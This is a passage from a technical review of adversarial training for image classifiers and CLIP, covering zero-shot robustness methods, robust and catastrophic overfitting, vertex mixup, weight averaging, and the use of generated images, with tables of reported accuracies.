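All these methods train on the end point of the attack. A multi-step attack produces a series of images that starts at the clean one and eventually crosses the decision boundary. In *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models by Closed-form Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) argue that the intermediate images carry more information about that boundary than the end point does. They form a triangle (a two-dimensional simplex) from the clean image and each pair of consecutive images, and train the model to give consistent predictions throughout it.

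Drawing many points from every triangle would be slow, so they replace the draws with a formula. A simplified version shows how this is possible. If the other two corners of a triangle lie at x + a and x + b, a random point in it is x + ua + vb, where u and v average 1/3, their squares average 1/6 and their product averages 1/12. Approximating the loss near x by its gradient g and its matrix of second derivatives H gives an average of

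L(x) + g·(a + b)/3 + (aᵀHa + bᵀHb + aᵀHb)/12.

The formula averages over infinitely many points, so no sampling is needed. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues similarly derive an upper bound on their loss from first and second derivatives at the clean image.

The triangles form a vicinity in the sense of vicinal risk minimisation, but their corners come from the attack, so they cover far more harmful points than random noise would. The method's main weakness is its approximation, which describes the loss only near the clean image, as the theory of mixup does. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues report the best robustness at the time across 15 datasets, but the 2026 comparison by Cui and colleagues doesn't include their method.

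### Robustness on datasets the model never trained on

Two 2026 methods try to preserve CLIP's knowledge more selectively than FARE does. *AGFT* (2026) replaces the correct label in the TeCoA loss with the original model's probabilities for the clean image. If CLIP assigned an image 70% to "cat" and 20% to "fox", the new model is trained to match both values. This still protects only the differences between the listed descriptions, so if the list contained only "cat" and "dog", information about the sofa would again be unprotected.

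Cui and colleagues look for meaningful directions beyond the list. Their method, TRAG, slightly changes the numbers that represent the words of a known description and records which way the text vector moves. It then penalises changes in the image vector most heavily along those directions, giving more weight to descriptions that fit the image. FARE penalises changes in every direction equally, including directions that correspond to no difference in meaning.

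The table shows results from Cui and colleagues for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. Their averages include ImageNet, but the last two columns here exclude it to show what carries over to the 15 other datasets. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), is designed to keep the model's attention on the image regions that match the text.

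| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | 0.3% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 55.7% | 23.3% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 56.9% | 23.8% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| AGFT | 59.9% | 32.8% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 71.2% | 41.5% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

Robustness on the fine-tuning dataset poorly predicts robustness on other datasets. TGA-ZSR beats FARE by 15 points on attacked ImageNet images, but on the other datasets it trails FARE by a point under attack and has much lower clean accuracy. TRAG has the best results of the fine-tuned models in all four columns, but its lead over AGFT under attack drops from 8.7 points on ImageNet to 1.0 on the other datasets.

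Accuracy on clean images falls much more on some datasets than on others. TeCoA lowers it from 97.3% to 90.2% on STL-10, which contains common animals and vehicles, but from 83.5% to 41.8% on photographs of food and from 58.6% to 25.3% on car models. On satellite images, every method tested lowers CLIP's accuracy from 43.7% to between 11% and 23%. Similarity to ImageNet probably explains part of this pattern, although telling one car model from another also depends on fine details that are easy to attack.

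*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) fine-tunes on captions that give an object's properties as well as its name, and reports better robustness on new datasets. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the method was only slightly more robust than FARE. Its accuracy under attack on the 15 other datasets was 30.2%, half a point higher than FARE's, and its clean accuracy was a point lower.

Scores for the same method also differ between papers. For FARE fine-tuned at 2/255, Cui and colleagues report 23.8% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, while Khodabandeh and colleagues report 19.3%. Clean accuracy differs by a similar amount, so the two groups evidently trained different models. A one-point lead in either paper could therefore depend on training details.

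The perturbation budget affects accuracy more than the choice among the best methods does. When training and testing use the same budget, TRAG averages 63.7% accuracy on clean images and 44.4% on attacked images across all 16 datasets at 1/255, but 54.6% and 22.2% at 4/255. At the larger budget, even the best method tested loses 11 points of CLIP's clean accuracy and misclassifies more than three quarters of attacked images.

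## Why do models overfit to synthetic neighbourhoods?

During adversarial training, a model can become more robust to attacks on the training images while becoming less robust to attacks on new ones. Long PGD training causes this gradually, while single-step training can destroy a network's robustness within one pass over the data. Models can also rely on features that look dependable only because the training set is small, or learn from virtual examples with the wrong labels. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

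### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely falls even after a network has memorised its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that prolonged adversarial training can lower robust test accuracy. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They call this decline in accuracy robust overfitting.

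It appeared on all four datasets tested, including SVHN, a set of house number photos. The table gives robust test accuracy at its peak and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Cap on each value | Cap on Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% → 54.4% | 74.8% → 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 71.6% → 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 43.2% → 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% → 14.5% | 37.0% → 5.2% |

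The ImageNet results come from training published robust models further. With a cap on each value, final accuracy varied by about nine points from pass to pass, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline and gave a lower peak. Making the network wider raised both the peak and the final accuracy but left a large gap between them. Early stopping worked better than either, saving the network at intervals and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on images held out from training. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, this selected a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust test accuracy, only 0.2 points below the best version in the run.

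Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting, including cutout, which masks a square of each training image. In the first row below, the middle column refers to the version of the model chosen using held-out images.

| Remedy | End of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
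| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images labelled by a model | 52.9% | 59.8% |

No other remedy did better than early stopping by the end of training. Only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy, but they also made it vary so much between passes that the developer still has to choose when to stop.

TRADES looked about nine points more robust than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but its published result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. A PGD-trained network with early stopping reached 57.7% under the attack Zhang and colleagues used, slightly more than the 56.6% they published for TRADES. Most of TRADES's original lead therefore seems to come from when training stopped. The same may be true of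 ten-pass fine-tuning's lead over a long PGD run.

### Three explanations for the decline

One explanation is memorisation. Bunk and colleagues point out that PGD-trained networks typically resist their own training attack on nearly 100% of the training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Memorising an odd image does little harm in ordinary training, because the decision boundary needs only a tiny pocket around it. In adversarial training the pocket has to extend at least ε in every direction, so any test image of another class within 2ε of the odd image becomes vulnerable. Photographs of different things are seldom that close together, so to explain the gap the pockets would have to extend further than training requires. This is plausible for networks that generalise from each example.

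A shortage of data makes memorisation more likely. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust accuracy can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, using a model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Suppose each example has 3,072 features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. A linear classifier takes its weights from the average of the training examples, after flipping the sign of those in the second class. *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) reproduces bounds showing that a single training example almost certainly gives this classifier a clean error of at most 2.1%. The same guarantee for error under attack requires 9 examples if the attacker can change every feature by 0.25, and 53 if the attacker can change it by 0.5. This need for more data helps explain the gap between training and test accuracy,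 but not why test accuracy falls late in training.

Another explanation is label noise inside the neighbourhood. An attack can make a cat photograph more ambiguous, so that people would call only 80% of such images cats, but the training label still assigns "cat" a probability of 100%. In an ordinary dataset, some similar images would carry other labels, and the network would learn the 80% from the mixture. Adversarial examples all keep the labels of their originals, so nothing corrects the network's overconfidence. If the true probability is 80%, predicting 99% raises the expected cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.93. But the predicted class is still correct, so label noise explains rising test loss more directly than falling accuracy.

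The third explanation is that training can settle at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Test images produce a slightly different loss surface from training images, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss may have a much higher test loss. Suppose one network has a robust training loss of 0.1 that rises to 0.9 when the weights shift slightly, while another has a loss of 0.3 that rises only to 0.4. Continued training favours the first, but the second may do better on new images. Sharpness must be measured carefully, however, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes how much a shift of fixed size affects the loss.

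### Collapse within a single pass

Single-step training can fail much faster. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM starting from the unaltered image, the networks ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Stopping before the collapse kept robust accuracy at 38.86%, but the network had not finished learning and had only 71.14% clean accuracy.

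*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records the collapse in a ResNet-18. Around the 23rd pass, the network's accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which shows that it had learned to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

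The earlier example with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let the loss rise by 2a + b − kab, where a and b are the changes to the two inputs as fractions of the budget. The gradient at the original image is (2, 1) for any k, so FGSM always moves to a = b = 1.

| k | Rise at the FGSM point | Highest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

FGSM training penalises the rise in loss after a single gradient step. A network can remove that rise by making the loss more curved around the input, which makes stronger attacks more damaging. PGD training discourages this because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so its later steps follow the curve.

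Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ), with η drawn uniformly from the budget.

An alignment of 1 means that both gradients point the same way, as they do if the loss is linear. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The collapse also happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights. In that network, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Attempts to trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks failed.

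Networks usually start training with high alignment, about 0.85 for the ResNet-18, which explains why FGSM works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for a very wide single-layer network with random weights. That result does not cover fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights, so developers who fine-tune with single-step attacks should check accuracy under PGD from the start.

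### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point prevented the collapse in their experiments, unless the step was too long. Models trained with a step of 16/255, twice the budget, had no robustness. They suggested that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always changes each value by the full budget.

To test whether a lack of intermediate values is harmful by itself, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with PGD but pushed every change to the full budget. Its robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the lack of intermediate values does no harm by itself. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With a random start and the recommended step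 of 10/255, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with that plain step and early stopping gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

The length of the perturbations can't be the whole explanation. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes a later method, N-FGSM, that prevents the collapse even though its perturbations are stronger and no longer clipped to the budget. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) adds noise to the image itself and attributes the benefit to a more linear loss near the image rather than to more varied data. Local linearity fits all these results better than variety or length, but it does not explain why the loss starts to become less linear when it does during training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* also states that the earlier remedies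 do not adequately explain the mechanism.

A random start often only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. A random start also fails at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, with no robustness left at 10/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM without a random start can recover from each collapse if the developer then runs a few batches of PGD training.

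### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce it by making them smaller. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation budgets up to 32/255 or in runs of 200 passes over the data, and it produced nearly as much robustness as ten-step PGD training.

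The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through the gradient. Training then takes roughly three quarters as long as seven-step PGD training, so FGSM loses much of its speed advantage. The noise method simplifies GradAlign by dropping the alignment calculation.

GradAlign is also unnecessary where FGSM doesn't collapse. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training stayed stable at 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three passes, while plain FGSM did not. This is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs enough to rule out chance.

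Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Training with GradAlign for more than 30 passes still slightly reduced robust test accuracy. A developer who uses single-step training therefore needs to watch for both a sudden drop in accuracy under PGD and a slow decline in robust test accuracy.

### Features that look reliable by chance

Lee and colleagues describe another problem, adversarial feature overfitting. In their model, a label y is 1 or −1 and an input has d + 1 features. The first feature is strong, with an average of y and very little noise. The other d are weak, with an average of ηy (where η is below 1) and a much larger standard deviation σ. But the training set is so small that, by chance, c of the weak features look exactly like the strong one.

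If the attacker's budget ε exceeds η, an attack can reverse the average of each weak feature that the training set represents accurately, so adversarial training drives the weights of these d − c features to zero. It keeps the c features that look strong by chance, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the truly strong one.

Lee and colleagues compare this outcome with the weights that minimise the variance of the classifier's score on the true distribution. They keep the weights positive with a sum of 1, and give equal weight to all features that look alike in training. Each of the d − c accurately represented weak features should then get a weight of about

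c / (cd + 2c + 1).

With c = 10 and d = 100, each of 90 features gets a weight of about 0.0098, and together they have 88% of the total weight. Adversarial training gives these 90 features no weight and puts 1/11 on each of the other 11. This makes the variance of the score about 0.083σ² instead of 0.0098σ², more than eight times as large, because ten noisy features now have most of the weight.

The example shows how a small sample can mislead adversarial training, but its "best" weights are not the most robust ones. Changing the weights also changes the average score, which the variance does not measure. With η = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and σ = 1, an attack lowers the score in favour of the correct class by 0.25, since the weights sum to 1.

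| Weights | Average score under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| After adversarial training | 0.023 | 47% |
| Lowest variance | −0.041 | 66% |

Spreading the weight over weak features makes the classifier's predictions more consistent, but under attack they are consistently wrong. Spreading the weight can reduce the robust error if η is sufficiently larger than ε, but then the attack no longer reverses the weak features, so the argument that training removes them fails. The model therefore supports the claim that adversarial training can come to rely on accidental features, but not the claim that restoring weight to the weak features would improve robustness.

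### Adversarial vertex mixup

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose trains on points between the clean image and a point beyond its adversarial example. If PGD finds the perturbation δ, the adversarial vertex is x + γδ. The method draws a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and trains on

x̂ = αx + (1 − α)(x + γδ),

with a label that blends in the same proportion between one for the clean image and a softer one for the vertex.

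For CIFAR-10, they set γ = 2 and label the vertex 10% for each of the ten classes. At α = 0.5, the input is the usual PGD example, and its label is 55% for the correct class and 5% for each of the others. At lower values of α, the input can lie outside the attacker's budget, and the label is even softer. The network thus learns to lose confidence gradually along the direction of the attack.

The table compares wide networks trained with PGD alone, with PGD and label smoothing (80% on the correct class), and with vertex mixup. The margin attack is again PGD with a margin loss.

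| Dataset | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vertex mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 61.29% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 62.10% | 28.81% | 26.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vertex mixup | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |

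Vertex mixup greatly improves clean accuracy, but much of its apparent robustness depends on which attack is used to test it. On CIFAR-100, its 13-point gain over PGD training shrinks to half a point under the margin attack, and ordinary label smoothing does better than vertex mixup on that test. A likely reason is that the soft labels give all wrong classes the same probability, so the network learns to give those classes similar scores, which weakens attacks on the cross-entropy, as it did with GAIRAT.

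Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those in training. They think this is because linear interpolation makes a network fit the training distribution too tightly. To test this, they trained a network with mixup on images with added Gaussian noise. It classified 94.85% of noisy test images correctly but only 92.56% of clean ones.

The published gains are also hard to reproduce. In a separate test of settings, Lee and colleagues report 53.19% accuracy under ten-step PGD for the same vertex and labels that give 62.67% in their main comparison. In *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023) retrained the method and tested it under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was higher than the original result on CIFAR-10, at 65.01%, but 11 points lower on CIFAR-100, at 27.05%. Their own method, which perturbs different parts of an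 image by different amounts, falls from 80.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD to 56.90% under a margin attack, so its PGD result is no better a guide to robustness than the earlier method's.

Lee and colleagues got their best result, 71.88% under the margin attack on CIFAR-10, by combining vertex mixup with feature scattering. This is weak evidence of robustness unless the combination also withstands AutoAttack and the feature attack that defeated feature scattering alone.

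### Virtual examples with the wrong label

Blending two images can produce one that belongs to a third class. Suppose a single measurement places cats at 0, foxes at 1 and dogs at 2. An equal blend of a cat and a dog lies at 1, and mixup labels it half cat and half dog. Training on this blend teaches the model to assign zero probability to "fox" for an input that looks exactly like a fox. Researchers call this manifold intrusion, because the blend lands on another class's manifold, the region where its realistic images lie. Adachi and colleagues raise the possibility that this also happens in vertex mixup, although its blends stay much closer to the original image.

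A small α in mixup's Beta distribution reduces the risk, because most blends then stay close to one of their parent images. Even correctly labelled blends may not help adversarial training. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that plain mixup damages robustness by encouraging linear behaviour.

Attacking the blended image can also create a mismatch between the image and its label. If an image labelled 80% cat and 20% dog moves towards the cat, the label's cat share should rise, but ordinary mixup keeps it fixed. In Bunk and colleagues' extreme case, the perturbation cancels the dog's contribution, leaving an unaltered cat with a 20% dog label. They correct this by calculating the label from the attacked image's position between its two perturbed parents.

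The extreme case should be very rare at the usual budget. To turn an 80% blend back into the cat, the attacker has to push the cat image away from the dog by a quarter of the difference between them. With a cap of 8/255, that is possible only if the two images differ by at most 32/255 in every colour value, and so look very similar. If they differ by 0.8 in some value, a push in that direction can shift the proper label only from 80% cat to about 83%.

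Large perturbation budgets can create false labels without any blending, because they can allow a cat image and a dog image to be changed into the same image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can assign only one label to that grey image, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. A higher figure at that budget would prove the attack was too weak.

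A budget of 8/255 is far below this limit, but it can still obscure the few details that distinguish an already ambiguous image. Reducing the budget for such images would avoid the false label, and softening the label would reduce the harm. Early stopping leaves the false labels in place and only ends training before the network has fitted many of them.

### Averaging weights, perturbing weights and softening labels

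Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the ones that training produces:

θ_avg ← τθ_avg + (1 − τ)θ, with τ slightly below 1.

Suppose the loss is θ² and training keeps jumping between θ = −1 and θ = 1. Both points have a loss of 1, but their average, θ = 0, has a loss of 0. Averaging the weights can thus find a low-loss point that training keeps jumping over. It needs no extra gradient calculations, though the averaged weights will eventually overfit too if the weights being averaged keep drifting in a harmful direction. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) combines averaging with a penalty on abrupt changes in the network's output, for single-step training.

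Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, searches for flat regions directly. It adds a second attack, this time on the weights:

min over θ, max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of L(θ + v, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

The change v to each layer is limited to a small fraction of that layer's size, which largely avoids the problem of rescaled layers. In the earlier example of two networks, the losses compared would now be 0.9 and 0.4, so training would favour the flatter network. RiFT uses nearly the same calculation to find the layer it can safely fine-tune. One step of the weight attack adds about one forward and one backward pass to each update, a modest increase when PGD already takes eight or more.

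Soft labels address false certainty rather than sharpness, and take almost no extra computation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, smoothed labels added 4.5 points under PGD and 3.3 under the margin attack, so most of the gain remained under the second attack, whereas vertex mixup kept only about half of its gain. But label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, even if an ambiguous cat looks much more like a fox than a lorry. Using another model's predictions as the target can preserve such differences, but it also passes on that model's mistakes.

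Weight averaging, weight perturbation and soft labels can be combined because they change different things. Averaging changes which weights the developer keeps, perturbation changes which weights training reaches, and soft labels change the training target. All three still need a held-out set and an attack that differs from the one used in training. Averaging and perturbation are less likely than soft labels to make PGD test results misleading, because they don't train the network to equalise the scores of the wrong classes.

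Changing the training images is a less certain remedy. *The Power of Many* (2025) systematically compares image augmentations and finds that they bring only limited gains in robustness, much as Rice and colleagues found for cutout and mixup. It proposes computing one universal adversarial transformation before training and applying it to all the images, alone or with other augmentations. This removes the attack from the training loop but gives the network a fixed pattern to learn. FGSM training collapsed even though its perturbations changed with every update, so a transformation that never changes needs especially careful testing against multi-step attacks.

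## How much do extra and generated images help?

Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, only extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy. Most later progress on CIFAR-10 has relied on such images. Researchers first collected more photographs, then trained generative models to make new images.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, also show how the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows with the number of features, d. In their Gaussian model, features average 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to d^(1/4) makes a single feature almost useless for large d, but all the features together separate the classes well.

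The linear classifier again takes its weights from the average of n sign-flipped training examples, so each weight varies around 1 with standard deviation s = d^(1/4)/√n. If a is the average absolute weight, an attacker who can shift every feature by ε typically causes an error rate of about

Φ( −d^(1/4) · (1 − εa) / √(1 + s²) ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error. With d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, one training example gives an ordinary error of about 16%. Under an attack with ε = 0.25, the same classifier's error rises to 69%, and bringing it down to 16% takes seven examples. With the 150,528 features of a typical ImageNet input, one example still gives an ordinary error of 16%, but reaching 16% error under the same attack takes about 26 examples.

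Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging achieves a low robust error with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate this limit with explicit constants. At the noise level above, any algorithm with at most

ε²√d / (8 log d)

examples has an expected robust error of practically 50%. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, this comes to 0.05 examples, so the theorem rules out nothing at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With ten billion features, it proves that 33 examples are too few. The theorem therefore establishes that a gap can exist, but the evidence that it matters for photographs comes from experiments. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of SVHN, the house-number dataset, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy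 did.

The number of extra examples that robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly 1 or −1, rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds its input needs no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Qi and Wilder (2019) prove that for networks whose units have only two possible outputs, a standard upper bound on the number of examples is the same with and without an attacker, though the numbers actually required may still differ. A larger training set can also widen the difference in performance between a robust model and an ordinary one, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust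 Models* (2020).

### Photographs without labels

Collecting labels is expensive, but an ordinary classifier can supply most of them. In Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses its guesses as labels for the unlabelled images (called pseudo-labels), and then trains a robust network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The Gaussian example shows why some wrong labels do little harm. If the first classifier mislabels 16% of the examples, these cancel part of the signal from the other 84%, leaving 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of the signal that correct labels would give. The averaged weights are shorter but point in almost the same direction, and a linear classifier's answers don't depend on the length of its weights. Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training needs at most a constant multiple of the examples that fully labelled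 training needs to reach the same low robust error. If only a fraction of the unlabelled data is relevant to the task, the number of relevant examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" used a classifier to select 500,000 extra training images for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The resulting network had 62.5% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack at 8/255, and it scores about six points higher than the original TRADES network on RobustBench. Ordinary self-training with the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only if the network trains on attacked versions of them.

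On SVHN, replacing the pseudo-labels with true ones added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones. The main obstacle was finding suitable images. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many tasks never had a comparable collection.

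### Images from a generator

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the collected photographs with generated ones. They first train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The generator then produces new images, the classifier labels them, and a robust network trains on

α · (robust loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (robust loss on generated images).

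Their best generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

The table shows how a million images from each generator affect a wide network. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier, and a lower value means they are more alike. The accuracies are measured against AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, at 8/255.

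| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% |

Even the fitted Gaussians helped slightly, although their images are coloured blurs. FID doesn't fully predict the benefit, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but DDPM gives 2.5 points more robustness. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 memorised some of its training images. Their evidence is weak, because the shares of its images with their nearest neighbour in the training set (28.1%) and in the test set (27.2%) are nearly equal.

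A larger network trained with 100 million DDPM images reached 66.10% robust accuracy. The same network design had reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real photographs. The run with generated images therefore matched the one with extra real photographs, although it also trained for much longer.

### How can the same 50,000 images yield more?

A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set gets all its information about the world from that set. In the Gaussian example, a generator fitted to the n examples would not help at all. It would produce new examples around the average it had estimated, and averaging a million of these would return the same estimate. The limit Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator first.

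Generated images must therefore help because ordinary adversarial training does not extract all the information in the original images. A diffusion model and a classifier are built on different assumptions about how images vary, and the diffusion model apparently fills the gaps between training examples more realistically. Standard augmentation produces images much closer to the originals. Among mixup images, 90% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and only 4% in the test set, whereas for DDPM images each share was about 29%.

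Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. The classifier that labels the generated images must be right on every realistic image, and the generator must match the true distribution. If the network being trained has unlimited capacity, the generator only has to cover all realistic images, provided it doesn't produce adversarial examples that fool the labelling classifier. No real system meets these conditions, but moderate violations are not disastrous. Lowering the labelling classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 74.5% reduced robust accuracy from 60.7% to 58.2% on the smaller network and from 63.6% to 59.8% on the larger one. The larger network lost more, perhaps because it fitted more of the wrong labels.

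### Labels, filters and proportions

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same training procedure but generated images with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their version takes the class as an input, so each image comes with a label. With a million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35%, compared with 62.45% for a version of EDM that ignores classes.

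To get a million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. This filtering removes failed and mislabeled images, but probably also some ambiguous ones near the decision boundary. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

Real images make up a fixed share of every batch, 30% with a million generated images and usually 20% with more. A pass still consists of 50,000 images, so at 30% it contains 15,000 real ones and 35,000 generated ones. Each real image is therefore used far more often than each generated one, which keeps the training distribution close to the real data. The best share depends on the generator. For the blurred Gaussian images, Gowal and colleagues found that 80% real was best and that less than 50% real did harm, whereas training on a million DDPM images alone worked better than training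 on the 50,000 real images alone.

The next table shows how the number of EDM images affected AutoAttack accuracy after 400 passes. The middle column is for the version chosen with held-out images.

| Generated images | Chosen version | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

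With 500,000 images or more, robust overfitting practically disappeared. The small gain beyond a million images doesn't show that more are useless, because most of the 50 million were never used. At 35,000 generated images per pass, 400 passes draw only 14 million. With 20 million images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A ten-pass fine-tuning run with passes of this size would use at most half a million images, so a developer who fine-tunes briefly has little reason to generate tens of millions.

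Wang and colleagues' largest network, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With generated images in the training set, none of the five augmentation schemes they added to ordinary cropping and flipping improved robust accuracy.

### Trading quality against quantity

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted formulas to the results. With N parameters in the network, D training images and image quality F measured by FID, their main formula for the robust loss is

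L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Neither affects the third, which falls only if the images become more realistic. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

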